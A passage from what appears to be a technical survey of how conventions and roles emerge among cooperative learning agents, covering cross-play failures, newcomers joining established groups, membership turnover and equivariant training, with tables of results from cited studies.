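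Whether roles help also depends on how the reward combines the agents' efforts. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2026) analyses rewards in which an inner function turns the agents' efforts on each task into a score, and an outer function turns the scores into a team reward. Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to spread over two tasks, and the team reward is the lower of the two scores. If a task's score is the sum of the efforts, the team earns 1 whether both agents split their effort evenly or each specialises in a different task. If the score is the largest single effort, the specialists still earn 1 but the even split earns only 0.5, so only this reward gives identical agents a reason to become different.

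A high specialisation score shows that two agents did different jobs, but it does not show that they could have swapped jobs. In an asymmetric kitchen, the agent nearer the pots may always become the cook, whereas agents in a kitchen with two mirror-image halves have to break the symmetry before they can specialise, as in the XOR game.

### Seven agents without role labels

Language models can also learn to divide a task. Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, trained models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to act in grid worlds. One world, Cleanup, has seven agents, a river and an orchard. Dirt builds up in the river, and apples grow only while the dirt stays below a threshold. The game rewards an agent for eating apples but not directly for cleaning. Training instead used the team's total number of apples as the reward, so the agents played a common-payoff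 game in which some had to clean while others ate.

At first, a bias towards one low-level action prevented any learning. When an untrained model had to choose single moves, turns or beams, it fired its cleaning beam in 96% of decisions, even when facing away from the dirt, and never turned towards the dirt first. Reinforcement learning on these raw actions raised the share to 98%, and the reward stayed at zero because the method could reinforce only actions that the model tried, which never included turning towards the dirt before firing.

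Mao and Perrault therefore gave each agent a menu of short behaviours, such as "clean the dirt at this spot", and left the individual steps to an ordinary planning program. The menu listed only behaviours that were possible at that moment. The program shuffled the options at every decision because the models tended to pick whichever one was labelled A.

All agents used the same underlying model, but each had its own adapter, a small set of extra trainable weights. The team played several episodes in each round of training. Every agent then became more likely to repeat its choices from episodes that earned more apples than the round's average, and less likely to repeat its choices from episodes that earned fewer.

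After training, three of the seven agents ate apples, three cleaned, and one, which Mao and Perrault call a helper, hardly moved. Nobody had assigned these roles. If the agents are interchangeable, training settled on one of 140 possible ways to fill them. The team averaged 93 apples per episode. Mao and Perrault also report 57 to 60 apples for each eater, which would total at least 171, so those counts probably cover more than one episode.

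To find out what made the roles possible, they changed one part of the method at a time. The comparison also included two other games, an Overcooked kitchen and Commons Harvest. In Commons Harvest, seven agents eat apples from six patches, and no agent needs a special role.

| Method | Cleanup (apples) | Overcooked (deliveries) | Commons Harvest (apples) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu, one adapter per agent | 93.3 | 6.8 | 95.7 |
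| Menu, one adapter for all agents | 0.1 | 2.3 | 90.4 |
| Free-form commands, one adapter per agent | 59.7 | 0 | 91.7 |
| Menu, no training | 0 | 0.2 | 76.6 |

When all the agents shared one adapter, the team occasionally collected about 55 apples in a training round, then lost the ability. This resembles the shared network in the XOR game, where one caller's update cancels the other's. Here, though, the adapter could probably have represented a different role for each agent, because the prompts that Mao and Perrault print include the agent's number and position, but it failed to learn those roles.

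Separate adapters were not enough either. When agents wrote their own commands instead of choosing from a menu, all seven ate apples, and the agent that ate the most changed from episode to episode. Mao and Perrault think a short menu lets each adapter settle into a few behaviours, which training can then strengthen.

They attribute who cleans and who eats to the adapters' random starting weights and to luck in the early episodes. That agrees with the growth of small differences in the XOR game. But they examined the roles in only one training run, so it's unclear whether the same agents would become cleaners again. The table also compares only one run per method, although the full method earned rewards with four different models and five runs of each.

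### Why reward cannot stand in for coordination

In Mao and Perrault's Overcooked experiment, the two cooks divided the work very unevenly, although the result looks like a success. The layout, called Asymmetric Advantages, separates the cooks but gives each everything needed to make soup. One agent used 69% of its choices to load onions and also did all the later steps. The other used 72% of its choices to wait. Neither ever put anything on the counter for its partner.

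Mao and Perrault then ran each trained agent alone in the same kitchen. One delivered four soups and the other delivered two, so each had learned the whole task. They repeated the test in a second layout, Forced Coordination, where one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. In that layout, the pair delivered 7.6 soups on average, while each agent alone delivered none.

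The two pairs earned similar rewards, 6.8 and 7.6 deliveries, yet only the second pair had to work together to earn anything. A team's reward measures how well it did the task, but it is evidence of coordination only if the agents could not have earned it separately.

Running agents alone is a limited test. The zeros in Forced Coordination were certain in advance, since no cook there can finish a soup without help, and the layout also fixes who must pass ingredients to whom. In Asymmetric Advantages, the pair delivered more than the busier agent did alone. The partner that mostly waited may have contributed something, or the busier agent may have cooked less well alone because it had never trained without a partner. Training an agent alone from the start would help distinguish these explanations.

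Agents' behaviour can also change more than their reward suggests. In Commons Harvest, a patch recovers only if at least one apple remains on it. In a separate test, training raised the harvest modestly, from 77 to 98 apples. Untrained agents had destroyed all six patches by about step 200 of 400, while trained agents still had between two and three at the end, because about two agents harvested while the others waited.

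### A convention for a whole group

Cooks who always work with the same partner can settle things between themselves. A rule such as driving on the left has to hold among agents that meet at random. Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the emergence of social conventions*, study how a population could arrive at one. Random pairs play a matching game in which each player gets 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Every agent follows a rule called "highest cumulative reward":

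1. When the agent meets a partner, it plays its current action and receives its reward.
2. It adds up the rewards that each of its two actions has earned over the last *m* rounds.
3. If the other action has a higher total than the current one, it switches. Otherwise it stays.

Suppose a driver who keeps left meets one driver who also keeps left and then two who keep right. Left now has a total of 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The driver has never tried right, so right has a total of 0, and the driver switches. If a mismatch earned 0 instead of the −1 penalty, an untried action could never have the higher total, and no one would ever switch.

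With two actions, the driver can infer the other driver's action from the reward without seeing it. A driver on the left who gets −1 knows the other driver was on the right. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that in this game the rule is equivalent to adopting the action the agent has encountered most often in others.

They require that the learning rule not use the names of agents or actions. In their example, a factory's robots must all use the same one of two attachment parts, which were invented after the robots were built. The designer couldn't have written "use part A" into the program, but could have written a rule for comparing whatever options turned up. Such a rule treats the two actions alike, so swapping their names throughout an agent's history swaps its choices. The symmetry breaks only because agents start with random actions and meet in a random order.

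Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that with a long enough memory the group eventually reaches a convention, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, and never leaves it. They also prove that no rule that relies only on an agent's own experience can reliably establish a convention among *n* agents in fewer than the order of *n* log *n* rounds, because an agent can't correct its first choice before it has met anyone. With one random pair per round, 100 agents need about 260 rounds on average before each has met another agent.

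Computer simulations with 100 agents showed how memory and the timing of decisions affect the speed:

- **Updating less often** slowed the group down. One might expect some delay to help, since agents would otherwise react to very little evidence, but agents that reconsidered their action every round did best.
- **Erasing everyone's memory at fixed intervals** also slowed the group down, and more so the shorter the interval.
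- **Erasing memory only after a switch** helped. After 800 rounds, more than 85% of the agents agreed in 3,298 of 4,000 trials, compared with 3,010 when agents remembered everything.
- **Remembering only recent rounds** helped too, as long as the window wasn't too short. A window of 2*n* to 3*n* rounds came close to the theoretical speed limit.

Old experience misleads because it describes a group that has since changed. Early on, about half of the agents play each action, and those meetings still count in an agent's totals when most of the group already agrees. Since each round involves two of the *n* agents, the best window covers only about four to six of an agent's own meetings. The value of keeping history also depends on how often agents reconsider their actions. When they reconsidered less often than about every 100 rounds, they did better by clearing their memory after each decision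 than by keeping their whole history.

Having more options slows the formation of conventions only moderately. For games with more than two actions, Shoham and Tennenholtz let agents see what their partners do and copy the most common action. The number of possible conventions had to grow more than fourfold to halve the number of successful trials. Groups of language models face a similar problem in naming games, where they must agree on one of several names.

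### Agents with different tastes

People often care which convention they share, though drivers don't care which side of the road everyone chooses. Köster and colleagues built conflicting preferences into a simulated world. Each of the 24 agents received its own reward, so this was not a common-payoff game.

The agents played in a field of 685 berry plants in five colours. Eating a ripe berry gave an agent a reward of 1, or 2 if the berry was the agent's favourite colour. Agents could recolour unripe berries and "zap" each other, which removed the target from the game for 200 steps of an 8,000-step episode. The more berries shared a colour, the faster berries of that colour ripened, and the effect grew steeply. All agents were therefore better off in a field of one colour than in a mixed one, but they had different favourite colours.

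Köster and colleagues prove that when a field is all one colour, no agent gains by changing it if each agent can recolour only a small part of the field and doesn't prefer its favourite colour too strongly. Recolouring would make the common colour ripen more slowly, and the agent would lose more from this than it gained from a few berries of its favourite colour.

The "degree of conventionality" measures how far a group followed a convention. It rises as the actual share of berries of each colour moves away from the share expected if every agent only pursued its own taste. If 11 of the 24 agents favour red, the expected share of red berries without a convention is 46%. With one common measure of distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, an all-red field would score 0.54 in this group.

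The measure works only in groups with different tastes. If every agent favoured red, an all-red field would score 0 however well the agents had coordinated. The score also doesn't show whether a pattern would last. Köster and colleagues also count a stable mixture of colours as a convention, but the definition used here excludes it because it leaves the coordination problem unsolved.

They separated the obstacles to a convention by varying the starting field and the agents' tastes:

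| Field at the start | Tastes | Obstacle | Group's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | All the same | None | Highest |
| One colour | Four equal groups | None, but unequal rewards | Highest |
| Five colours | All the same | Free riding | Lower |
| Five colours | Four equal groups | Free riding and starting up | Lowest |

The free-rider problem appears late in the process. Agents that preferred the same colour planted more of it in a mixed field, but stopped when it made up about 58% of the berries. All of them would have gained from a more uniform field, yet each earned more by eating while others planted. In a common-payoff game this conflict would disappear, because an agent that planted would receive the whole group's gain.

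The agents first faced a start-up problem. When four equal groups each planted a different colour, they undid each other's work, and an agent that planted had little prospect of seeing its colour take over. When the largest group was below a certain size, agents contributed little to the most common colour. Above that size, planting rose quickly to the level where free riding set in. Every run with high rewards had a large group, though having one did not guarantee success.

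The largest group could draw other agents to its preferred colour without being a majority. In longer training runs with groups of 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each group first planted its own colour. The agents that preferred blue then started planting red, the largest group's favourite, and those that preferred yellow followed later. A convention can also hold when no agent prefers it. Agents that all preferred red left a field alone if it was already completely yellow.

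Eight agents could shift the field towards their colour against sixteen others if their favourite berries were rewarding enough. Groups did better when their members cared equally than when a few were especially keen. Köster and colleagues had expected the opposite, because keen members might plant first and draw in the rest.

Salience could decide between groups of equal size. When the researchers made one of the five colours brighter than the others, it became the most common, whichever colour it was. They attribute this to how image-processing networks add up their inputs, which gives bright objects more influence. The bright colour served as a focal point because the agents shared a type of network, and therefore a bias, even though they had no shared culture.

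Two further variations changed the amount of conflict. Groups settled more firmly on one colour when their agents couldn't zap each other, and also when their agents liked all colours equally, which is the case closest to pure coordination.

The conventions changed slowly. In one test, Köster and colleagues trained 12 networks and drew 24 players from them at random for each episode, so that the most popular taste varied. The agents did not learn to switch to the colour that suited the current mix.

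### Road rules and limited perception

A convention is most useful to agents that can't easily react to each other. *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments* (Pal, Philion and colleagues, 2020) trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly. Each car received a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for colliding, with small penalties for jerky driving and slow progress. All the cars ran copies of one network, which was trained to maximise their total reward.

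Each car sensed its surroundings with a simulated laser scanner, which measured the distance to the nearest object in many directions, up to 50 metres away. The researchers deleted a random share of these readings at every step to imitate poor visibility. They also varied the number of cars.

At a crossroads with few cars, the cars curved around the centre as if on a roundabout. With more cars, they kept to lanes on one side of the road. They kept to their lanes more consistently when the scanner lost 25% or 50% of its readings, but at 75% they no longer learned well. A single car had no reason to obey traffic signals, but cars obeyed them more often as traffic became denser or perception worse.

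Being able to rely on where other cars will be helps a car with poor vision more than one that sees everything, which can steer around others as they come. Hawkins and Goldstone drew a similar conclusion about people who could adjust to each other in real time. However, poor perception wasn't strictly necessary for a convention to form, since eight cars with perfect scanners also formed two lanes on the right-hand side.

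Not all of the resulting road rules are conventions. The cars kept a safe distance from the car in front about 98% of the time, but physics and the collision penalty explain that. It is less obvious whether the order at a junction is a convention. In 85% of cases, the car that arrived first also left first. Pal and colleagues note that this order minimises the average wait when all crossings take equally long. Under that condition, however, any order that keeps the junction busy gives the same average wait, so "first come, first served" is partly arbitrary, unless making the first car brake for a later one adds delay.

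Lane choice on a one-way road is a clearer example of a convention. Some cars could accelerate harder and drive faster than others, and each car received its own performance rating as input. The faster cars settled on the right and the slower ones on the left, although the opposite arrangement would have separated them just as well. The rating distinguished the cars, so one shared network could produce two roles.

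All the cars used the same network, so they never had to reach agreement with separately learning drivers, whereas Köster's 24 agents did. Once the network favored the driver's right, every car kept right. Pal and colleagues describe the lanes that formed but not how often the cars settled on each side across many training runs, so the choice of right could reflect either chance or a built-in bias.

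The meaning of the traffic signals was also arbitrary. The cars saw the signals as three different numbers, not colours, and nothing in the task linked a particular number to stopping. The researchers had to watch the trained cars to work out which number had come to mean "red". Two fleets trained separately could therefore read the same signal in opposite ways.

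## What happens when partners change

Opposite readings of a traffic signal do no harm as long as each fleet of cars keeps to its own roads. Researchers change agents' partners in four ways, which answer different questions:

- Swapping partners between finished teams shows whether the teams' habits fit together. Nobody learns during the test.
- Placing one newcomer in an established group shows whether an agent can fit in with an existing convention.
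- Letting agents keep learning after the change shows whether mismatched partners can recover, and how fast.
- Replacing members gradually shows whether a convention outlasts the agents that formed it.

A pair can fail completely after a partner swap and still recover with a little training, so a result from one test is weak evidence about results on the others.

### Swapping partners between finished teams

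Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 if exactly one of them leads and 0 otherwise, as in the XOR game. Team X has learned that the agent in seat A leads and the agent in seat B follows, while Team Y has learned the reverse.

| Agent in seat A | Agent in seat B | Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's leader | X's follower | one leads | 1 |
| Y's follower | Y's leader | one leads | 1 |
| X's leader | Y's leader | both lead | 0 |
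| Y's follower | X's follower | both follow | 0 |

Self-play covers only the first two rows, so both teams get a perfect score. Both new pairs fail every time, which is worse than the 0.5 they would average by tossing coins.

Changing seats can help if each agent has its own network and ignores its seat. X's leader can then work with Y's follower as soon as one of them moves. But if each team shares a network that takes the seat number as input, X has learned to lead in seat A and Y has learned to lead in seat B. A copy of X and a copy of Y then fail in either seating arrangement, because both lead or both follow.

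Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, measure how much of a team's progress depends on the particular pair. They test each trained agent with the untrained version of its partner and split the team's gain into three parts:

team gain = agent's gain alone + partner's gain alone + remainder.

Two agents that start by tossing coins in the leader task earn 0.5 at first and 1 after training. A trained leader or follower still earns 0.5 with a partner that tosses coins, so the whole improvement comes from the combination of the two trained agents.

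In one of Luo and Li's navigation tasks, a team's score rose by 1.07, but the trained agent scored 0.12 lower with its original, untrained partner than it had before training. The agent may have learned to rely on a partner that moves sensibly, so the drop doesn't prove that it became less skilled. Luo and Li therefore tested agents with ten partners the agents had never trained with.

In Cramped Room, a small Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with a standard method scored 18.5 with the partners they trained with and 3.0 with new ones. Their score with new partners was 9.8 points lower than before training. The collision rate with new partners rose from about 10% to 28%, so the trained agents were probably getting in their new partners' way.

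### Clashing conventions or unfamiliar situations

Two agents can get a low cross-play score even when their conventions don't clash, because a new partner may take an agent into situations it never met in training, where it behaves badly whatever the partner does. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that such unfamiliar situations explain most failures in the original Overcooked kitchens.

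A guessing game illustrates the difference. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a numbered bulb. Whichever button she presses, Bob can identify the animal by whether the bulb's number is odd or even. But when Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs separately and then swapped their partners, many of the new pairs failed because each Bob had learned about only the few bulbs that its own Alice lit. A Bob trained with an Alice that pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with every partner.

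To test the explanation in Overcooked, researchers trained ten agents and, during training, repeatedly had them play with each other. The researchers saved every tenth state from these games and used the saved states as starting points for further training. Each agent still trained only with a copy of itself, so it saw situations that strangers create but never practised with a stranger. The table compares these agents with ten that had ordinary training. The last three rows show results for new kitchens, where only some agents can see which recipe to cook.

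| Kitchen | Ordinary training: own partner | Ordinary training: new partner | Added situations: own partner | Added situations: new partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Grounded Coordination, simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
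| Test-Time Protocol, simple | 145 | −81 | 161 | −55 |
| Demo Cook, simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

Cramped Room shows almost no drop here, unlike in Luo and Li's experiment. Overcooked usually gives 20 points per soup. If Luo and Li scored it that way, their agents delivered less than one soup per game on average, while Gessler's delivered about thirteen. The drop Luo and Li found may therefore be due more to beginners blocking each other than to conventions.

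The added situations almost closed the gap in Forced Coordination, which supports the objection. The evidence for it is weaker in the other two kitchens that had a large gap. About 40% of the gap remained in Counter Circuit and 60% in Coordination Ring, where Gessler and colleagues themselves suspect that two strategies are equally good. Besides making situations familiar, the method may also reduce a real clash, because an agent that starts halfway through another team's routine can learn to continue it.

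The gap mostly remained in the new kitchens. Agents that could see the recipe had learned private codes, such as placing an ingredient on the middle counter. New partners misread or missed these codes, and more experience of the kitchen can't teach an agent what an unfamiliar partner's code means.

Two measurements would help show whether mixed pairs score low because they get into unfamiliar situations or because their conventions clash. The first is to start an agent and its usual partner in the situations that mixed pairs get into. They share a convention, so a low score there points to unfamiliarity. The second is to find the highest average score that a single policy can earn across the whole range of partners without adjusting to each one. In the guessing game that score is perfect, so nothing clashes. In the leader task with equal numbers of leaders and followers, it is at most 0.5,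 however familiar the situation, and the shortfall from a perfect score measures the clash.

In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to predict each other's actions. Even blind agents, which had no observations or memory, scored 9.2 by settling on actions that the others could expect. Agents with both scored 10.0. When the researchers replaced two of the four with agents that followed fixed rules, the blind agents' score fell to 4.6. Unfamiliar observations can't explain the drop, because the blind agents observed nothing. The result shows that the agents depended on particular partners, but it doesn't show a clash between two conventions, because the new agents weren't following another team's equally good convention.

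Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, study a case closer to such a clash. Two agents earn a reward only if both go to the same one of two goals. Agents that had trained with many goal positions coped well with new positions, but their scores still dropped with new partners. The varied training had taught them how to reach either goal, but not which one a new partner would choose.

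### A newcomer in an established group

A driver who moves abroad faces many people who already agree with each other. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, studied this case in simulated traffic. Ten agents start at random places on the edge of a grid and drive to their goals, and each gets a new goal when it arrives. An agent sees where its goal is and which other agents are nearby. It receives:

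- 1 for reaching a goal;
- −5 for hitting another agent;
- −0.1 for hitting a wall.

With such a heavy collision penalty, agents could get stuck in the habit of never moving, so the researchers raised the penalty gradually over the first half of the 800,000 training episodes.

Of 20 trained groups, some learned to drive on the left and others on the right. An agent earned a high reward in its own group but a lower one when placed with nine agents from a group that drove on the other side.

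To prepare a newcomer, Lerer and Peysakhovich gave it a few observations of the group, each consisting of a situation and what one driver did in it. The newcomer then trained in simulation with nine simulated partners. Besides maximising reward, training made each agent's policy more likely to produce the observed actions, by adding to its objective

λ Σ log π(*a* | *s*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the policy takes the observed action *a* in situation *s*, and λ sets how much this counts.

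Twenty observations, two for each of the ten drivers, were enough to guide the newcomer's training to the group's convention, though far too few to teach it to drive by imitation alone. The newcomer learned to drive by practicing in simulation, so it needed the observations only to learn which side to use.

In the matching game, the observed actions would work like a starting bias. Lerer and Peysakhovich prove a similar result for games in which, when one player moves closer to a convention, the partner has reason to do so too. If each player repeatedly switches to the best response, starting with the observed actions never makes the group's convention harder to reach, and the right observation makes it reachable from more starting points.

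But the observations should guide learning without determining the result. Suppose five agents each choose A or B and are rewarded for every other agent that makes the same choice. If a rule forces one agent to keep choosing A, the other four can settle on B. That split would not last if the fifth agent were free to switch.

In other tasks, a new agent has to learn more from the observations. In a second experiment, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. A new speaker could learn the group's code by imitation alone, because it only had to learn one symbol per landmark. A new listener also had to learn to move to the right place, and imitation alone failed badly. Imitation combined with practice worked with relatively few observations.

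Observations can even lead agents to an outcome that they don't reach through ordinary training. In a version of the stag hunt, agents earned 1 for gathering a plant and 5 each for catching a stag together. Agents trained in the usual way didn't learn to hunt together in any run, but those that also had a moderate number of observations of hunters often did. This suggests that a newcomer can learn a convention that it would hardly ever have found by itself, though the two conventions here weren't equally good, because hunting together earned more than gathering plants.

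The method relies on the group having already settled on one convention. If the drivers were still changing sides, or if half kept left and half kept right, training on twenty observations could teach the agent the wrong convention.

### Learning after the change

An agent that meets a new partner doesn't have to relearn the whole task. A basketball player who joins a new team can still dribble, but has to learn the team's signals. In *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021) build this distinction between task skills and conventions into a network.

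One part of the network, the task module, learns what works with partners in general. A separate partner module learns what each partner does. To choose an action, the network multiplies the two modules' probabilities for each action and rescales the products to add up to 1. During training, an extra term pushes the task module towards the average of the best responses to all partners.

In a matching game with eight levers, if only one lever gives a reward, every partner pulls it, so the task module gives it a probability close to 1. If two levers give equal rewards and partners are evenly divided between them, each gets a probability of about one half and the other six get almost nothing. An agent that meets a new partner keeps its task module and starts with a fresh partner module. It chooses correctly from the start if only one lever gives a reward, and half the time if two do, compared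 with one time in eight if it knew nothing about the task. In the two-lever case, the partner module only has to learn which of the two to favour.

Shih and colleagues compared this network with a single network for all partners, a similar two-part network without the averaging term, and a standard method for learning new tasks quickly. They used three tasks:

- the lever game, including a version with partners modelled on people's choices;
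- a block-placing task in which only one player sees the target pattern and has to signal through its moves where the other's block belongs;
- a small version of Hanabi with a single colour.

In general, their network adapted best to new partners when it used the averaging term.

They also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to another. Twenty-three pairs had five tries at a lever game and then played a new one. Pairs matched much more often on their first try at the new game when it had the same two good levers than when it had two different ones.

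The separation depends on which partners the agent meets in training. If they all happened to pull the same one of two good levers, the task module would learn that convention as though it were a rule of the task. The model also treats a partner's behavior in one situation as independent of its behavior in another. In many real conventions the two are related. For example, someone who drives on the left will probably also overtake on the right.

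The new partners in these experiments don't adapt in return. The equations for the XOR game suggest that recovery wouldn't be easier if they did. Suppose the two leaders from teams X and Y meet and keep learning, one leading with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.98. Both become less inclined to lead, and only the gap of 0.01 determines which one ends up following. They take about 2.3 units of time to divide the roles. If one of them stops learning and keeps leading, the other becomes a follower in about 1 unit.

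Old habits add to the delay, because an agent that almost always leads rarely finds out what following would earn. Under the replicator dynamics, an agent whose partner always leads takes 4.6 time units to go from leading half the time to leading 1% of the time. If it starts out leading 99% of the time, it takes 9.2 units, twice as long.

Agents that adapt within a single game have a similar problem. Suppose one driver keeps left, an oncoming driver keeps right, and each then copies what the other did in the previous round. They swap sides and collide again, and this can go on forever. Either of them would have matched a driver who never switched sides by the second round.

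Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, observed such failures in trained agents. Most earlier methods produce agents that match a partner with a fixed convention within one to three steps. But these agents have learned to wait for their partner to commit, so they can get stuck when the partner waits too. ConventionPlay also trains agents with partners that can each adapt to some conventions but not others, so that the agents learn when to lead and when to follow.

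The table gives average scores for versions of two tasks in which all conventions earn the same reward. In Task-Relay, two agents divide up the steps of building an object. Fictitious co-play trains an agent with partners at different stages of learning, while SyKLRBR trains agents in levels, with agents at each level learning to respond to those at lower levels.

| Task | Method | Partners with a fixed convention | Partners that adapt |
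|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game, 20 rounds | Fictitious co-play | 95 | 66 |
| Matching game, 20 rounds | SyKLRBR | 95 | 64 |
| Matching game, 20 rounds | ConventionPlay | 94 | 86 |
| Task-Relay | Fictitious co-play | 90 | 83 |
| Task-Relay | SyKLRBR | 88 | 9 |
| Task-Relay | ConventionPlay | 83 | 83 |

Going by Sriraman and colleagues' scores, an adaptive partner was often harder to work with than a stubborn one. This doesn't really support their claim that equal payoffs pose little challenge because any shared convention will do. When both agents can adapt, they have to settle who adapts to whom, which turns even a matching game into something like an XOR game.

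Adapting to each other during training can also make agents too dependent on one partner. Luo and Li gave some agents a partner that learned in a separate copy of the task, so the partner never adjusted to them. After long training on a navigation task, these agents succeeded with 56% of new partners, compared with 46% for agents whose partners had learned alongside them.

### Replacing members gradually

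When members leave one at a time, each newcomer joins a group that mostly still follows the convention. Whether the convention survives depends on how fast newcomers learn it and how long they stay.

The gradient equations for the matching game give a rough estimate. Suppose many drivers meet at random and keep learning. Drivers leave at a rate *r*, and a newcomer who tosses a coin replaces each one. Let *M* be the average probability of going left minus the average probability of going right. Near the coin toss, learning increases *M* at a rate of 2*M* and turnover reduces it at a rate of *rM*, so

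d*M*/d*t* = (2 − *r*)*M*.

A convention can therefore form only if *r* is below 2, which means that the average driver stays for more than half a unit of time. This is also how long a newcomer needs to learn to keep left in a group where everyone already does. Below the critical rate, a group that favours the left settles at

*M* = *r* / (−2 ln(1 − *r*/2)).

| Average stay | Share of choices that are "left" | Meetings without a collision |
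|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 98% |
| 2 | 93% | 88% |
| 1 | 86% | 76% |
| 0.67 | 77% | 65% |
| 0.5 or less | 50% | 50% |

*Replicator dynamics with turnover of players* (2013) finds that, in games with two players and two actions, the group's behaviour shifts from one dominant strategy to the other at a critical turnover rate. Changing the turnover has the same effect as scaling all the payoffs and the speed of learning. Since smaller payoffs act like a higher temperature, turnover resembles extra exploration. In large groups, a little turnover does no harm. *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (2009) treats newcomers as part of the small share of agents that make mistakes in any round, and concludes that the group still converges and that newcomers catch up very quickly.

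Turnover can be useful, because old agents may be unable to change. In *Emergence of linguistic conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2018), agents choose words in proportion to their weights and add 1 to a word's weight each time it works. An agent with weights of 1,000 and 1 for two words uses the second about once in a thousand tries, and one success barely changes that. A new agent starts with weights of 1 and 1, so one success raises a word's probability from one half to two thirds. The model occasionally replaces a speaker with a new agent, which lets the group's language shift.

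A few experienced agents can pass on quite a complicated pattern. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained groups of six agents that met in random pairs to play Chicken, a game in which each player either insists or yields. Each agent had its own network and saw only who its opponent was. Unlike in a common-payoff game, the players' interests partly conflict:

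| A's reward, B's reward | B yields | B insists |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| A insists | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

In most groups, the agents formed a pecking order, in which each agent insisted against those below it and yielded to those above. The 300 groups produced 248 different hierarchies, so who ended up on top was largely arbitrary. A hierarchy persists because an agent that insists against a superior gets −10 instead of −2, while an agent that yields to an inferior gets 0 instead of 5. When the researchers made it harder for agents to recognise their opponents, the hierarchies weakened.

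Rachum and colleagues then put some experienced agents into new groups with untrained agents, which took over the identities of the missing members. They measured what share of the relationships between pairs of newcomers matched the original hierarchy. With two experienced agents and four newcomers, the median was 80%, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

The experienced agents may have passed on only their own relationships, with the remaining matches due to luck. Suppose each newcomer learns how the two experienced agents treat it, and generalises from this to the other newcomers. If an experienced agent ranks between two newcomers, it yields to one and insists against the other, which tells them apart. This happens for half of the newcomer pairs on average. If chance settles the rest, three quarters of the relationships will match on average, and the median group will match on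 five of the six pairs, or 83%.

The conflict of interest also limits how far the study applies to cooperation. An agent's superiors punish it for claiming a higher rank, although punishing it hurts them too. In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so a newcomer has no reason to contest a role. Taking the wrong role lowers everyone's reward, including the newcomer's, which may make such conventions easier to pass on.

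Newcomers can also work out a group's rules by watching. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) gave agents a list of possible rules and had them assume that everyone follows the same ones. If several agents walk past apples on someone else's land, a rule against taking them becomes more probable. The agents needed far less experience than agents that learn norms from punishment. They also kept up a set of norms as newcomers replaced experienced members, though obligations were harder to pass on than prohibitions. These agents had a built-in penalty for breaking rules they believed in, so the experiment doesn't show that a convention would survive on its payoffs alone.

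A pattern can even outlast the reason for it. In *Social coordination perpetuates stereotypic expectations and behaviors across generations*, Gelpí, Tang and colleagues (2024) simulated agents that collected wood or stone and sold it to a buyer, which was also a learning program. The buyer saw each agent's identity code, part of which showed the agent's group, and had to predict what the agent was selling. The sale succeeded only if the prediction was right. In some groups skilled woodcutters outnumbered skilled miners two to one, and in others the reverse was true.

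The buyer could have learned each agent's skill from its individual code, and did so when the codes were unrelated to skill. But in large populations it learned the group pattern first. It came to expect wood from everyone in a mostly woodcutting group, so the miners in that group increasingly sold wood too, which confirmed the expectation.

Gelpí and colleagues then replaced a fifth of the agents at a time with newcomers that were equally likely to be woodcutters or miners, whatever their group. The old pattern grew stronger with each replacement, although the difference in skill between the groups was disappearing. After replacing all the agents, the researchers replaced the buyer with an untrained one, which learned the same expectations. By then the opposite pattern would have suited the agents' skills equally well, so a response to a real difference had become much more arbitrary. The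 pattern also left the agents with a lower total reward than before the replacements.

The researchers never replaced the agents and the buyer at the same time. At every stage, one side still followed the old pattern, and the other side earned more by going along with it.

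## Training agents to avoid arbitrary conventions

An agent can learn an existing convention by watching a group or adjusting to a partner. Another approach is to train agents that never adopt arbitrary conventions, so that new partners have none to learn. A small game from Forkel and colleagues shows the possible benefit. Two players each choose one of three actions, and both receive the reward shown in the table.

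| | B: first | B: second | B: third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: first | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| A: second | −2 | 2 | 1 |
| A: third | 1 | 1 | 1 |

"Both first" and "both second" each earn 2 in self-play, the highest possible reward. If half the training runs settle on each, agents paired from different runs earn 2 half the time and −2 the other half, averaging 0. The third action earns 1 whatever the partner does, so agents that always choose it earn 1 in both self-play and cross-play.

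Swapping the first two actions leaves the table unchanged, so an equivariant policy must give them the same probability. If each player chooses one of those two with total probability *x*, the pair earns 1 − *x*² on average. The best equivariant policy is therefore to always choose the third action. Self-play training doesn't lead to this policy, because two partners who have settled on the same action no longer lose reward through mismatches.

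Forkel and colleagues also use a signalling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, each half the time, and has four options:

- send Bob the signal "on" or the signal "off", both of which are free;
- reveal the animal to Bob at a cost of 3;
- bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1.

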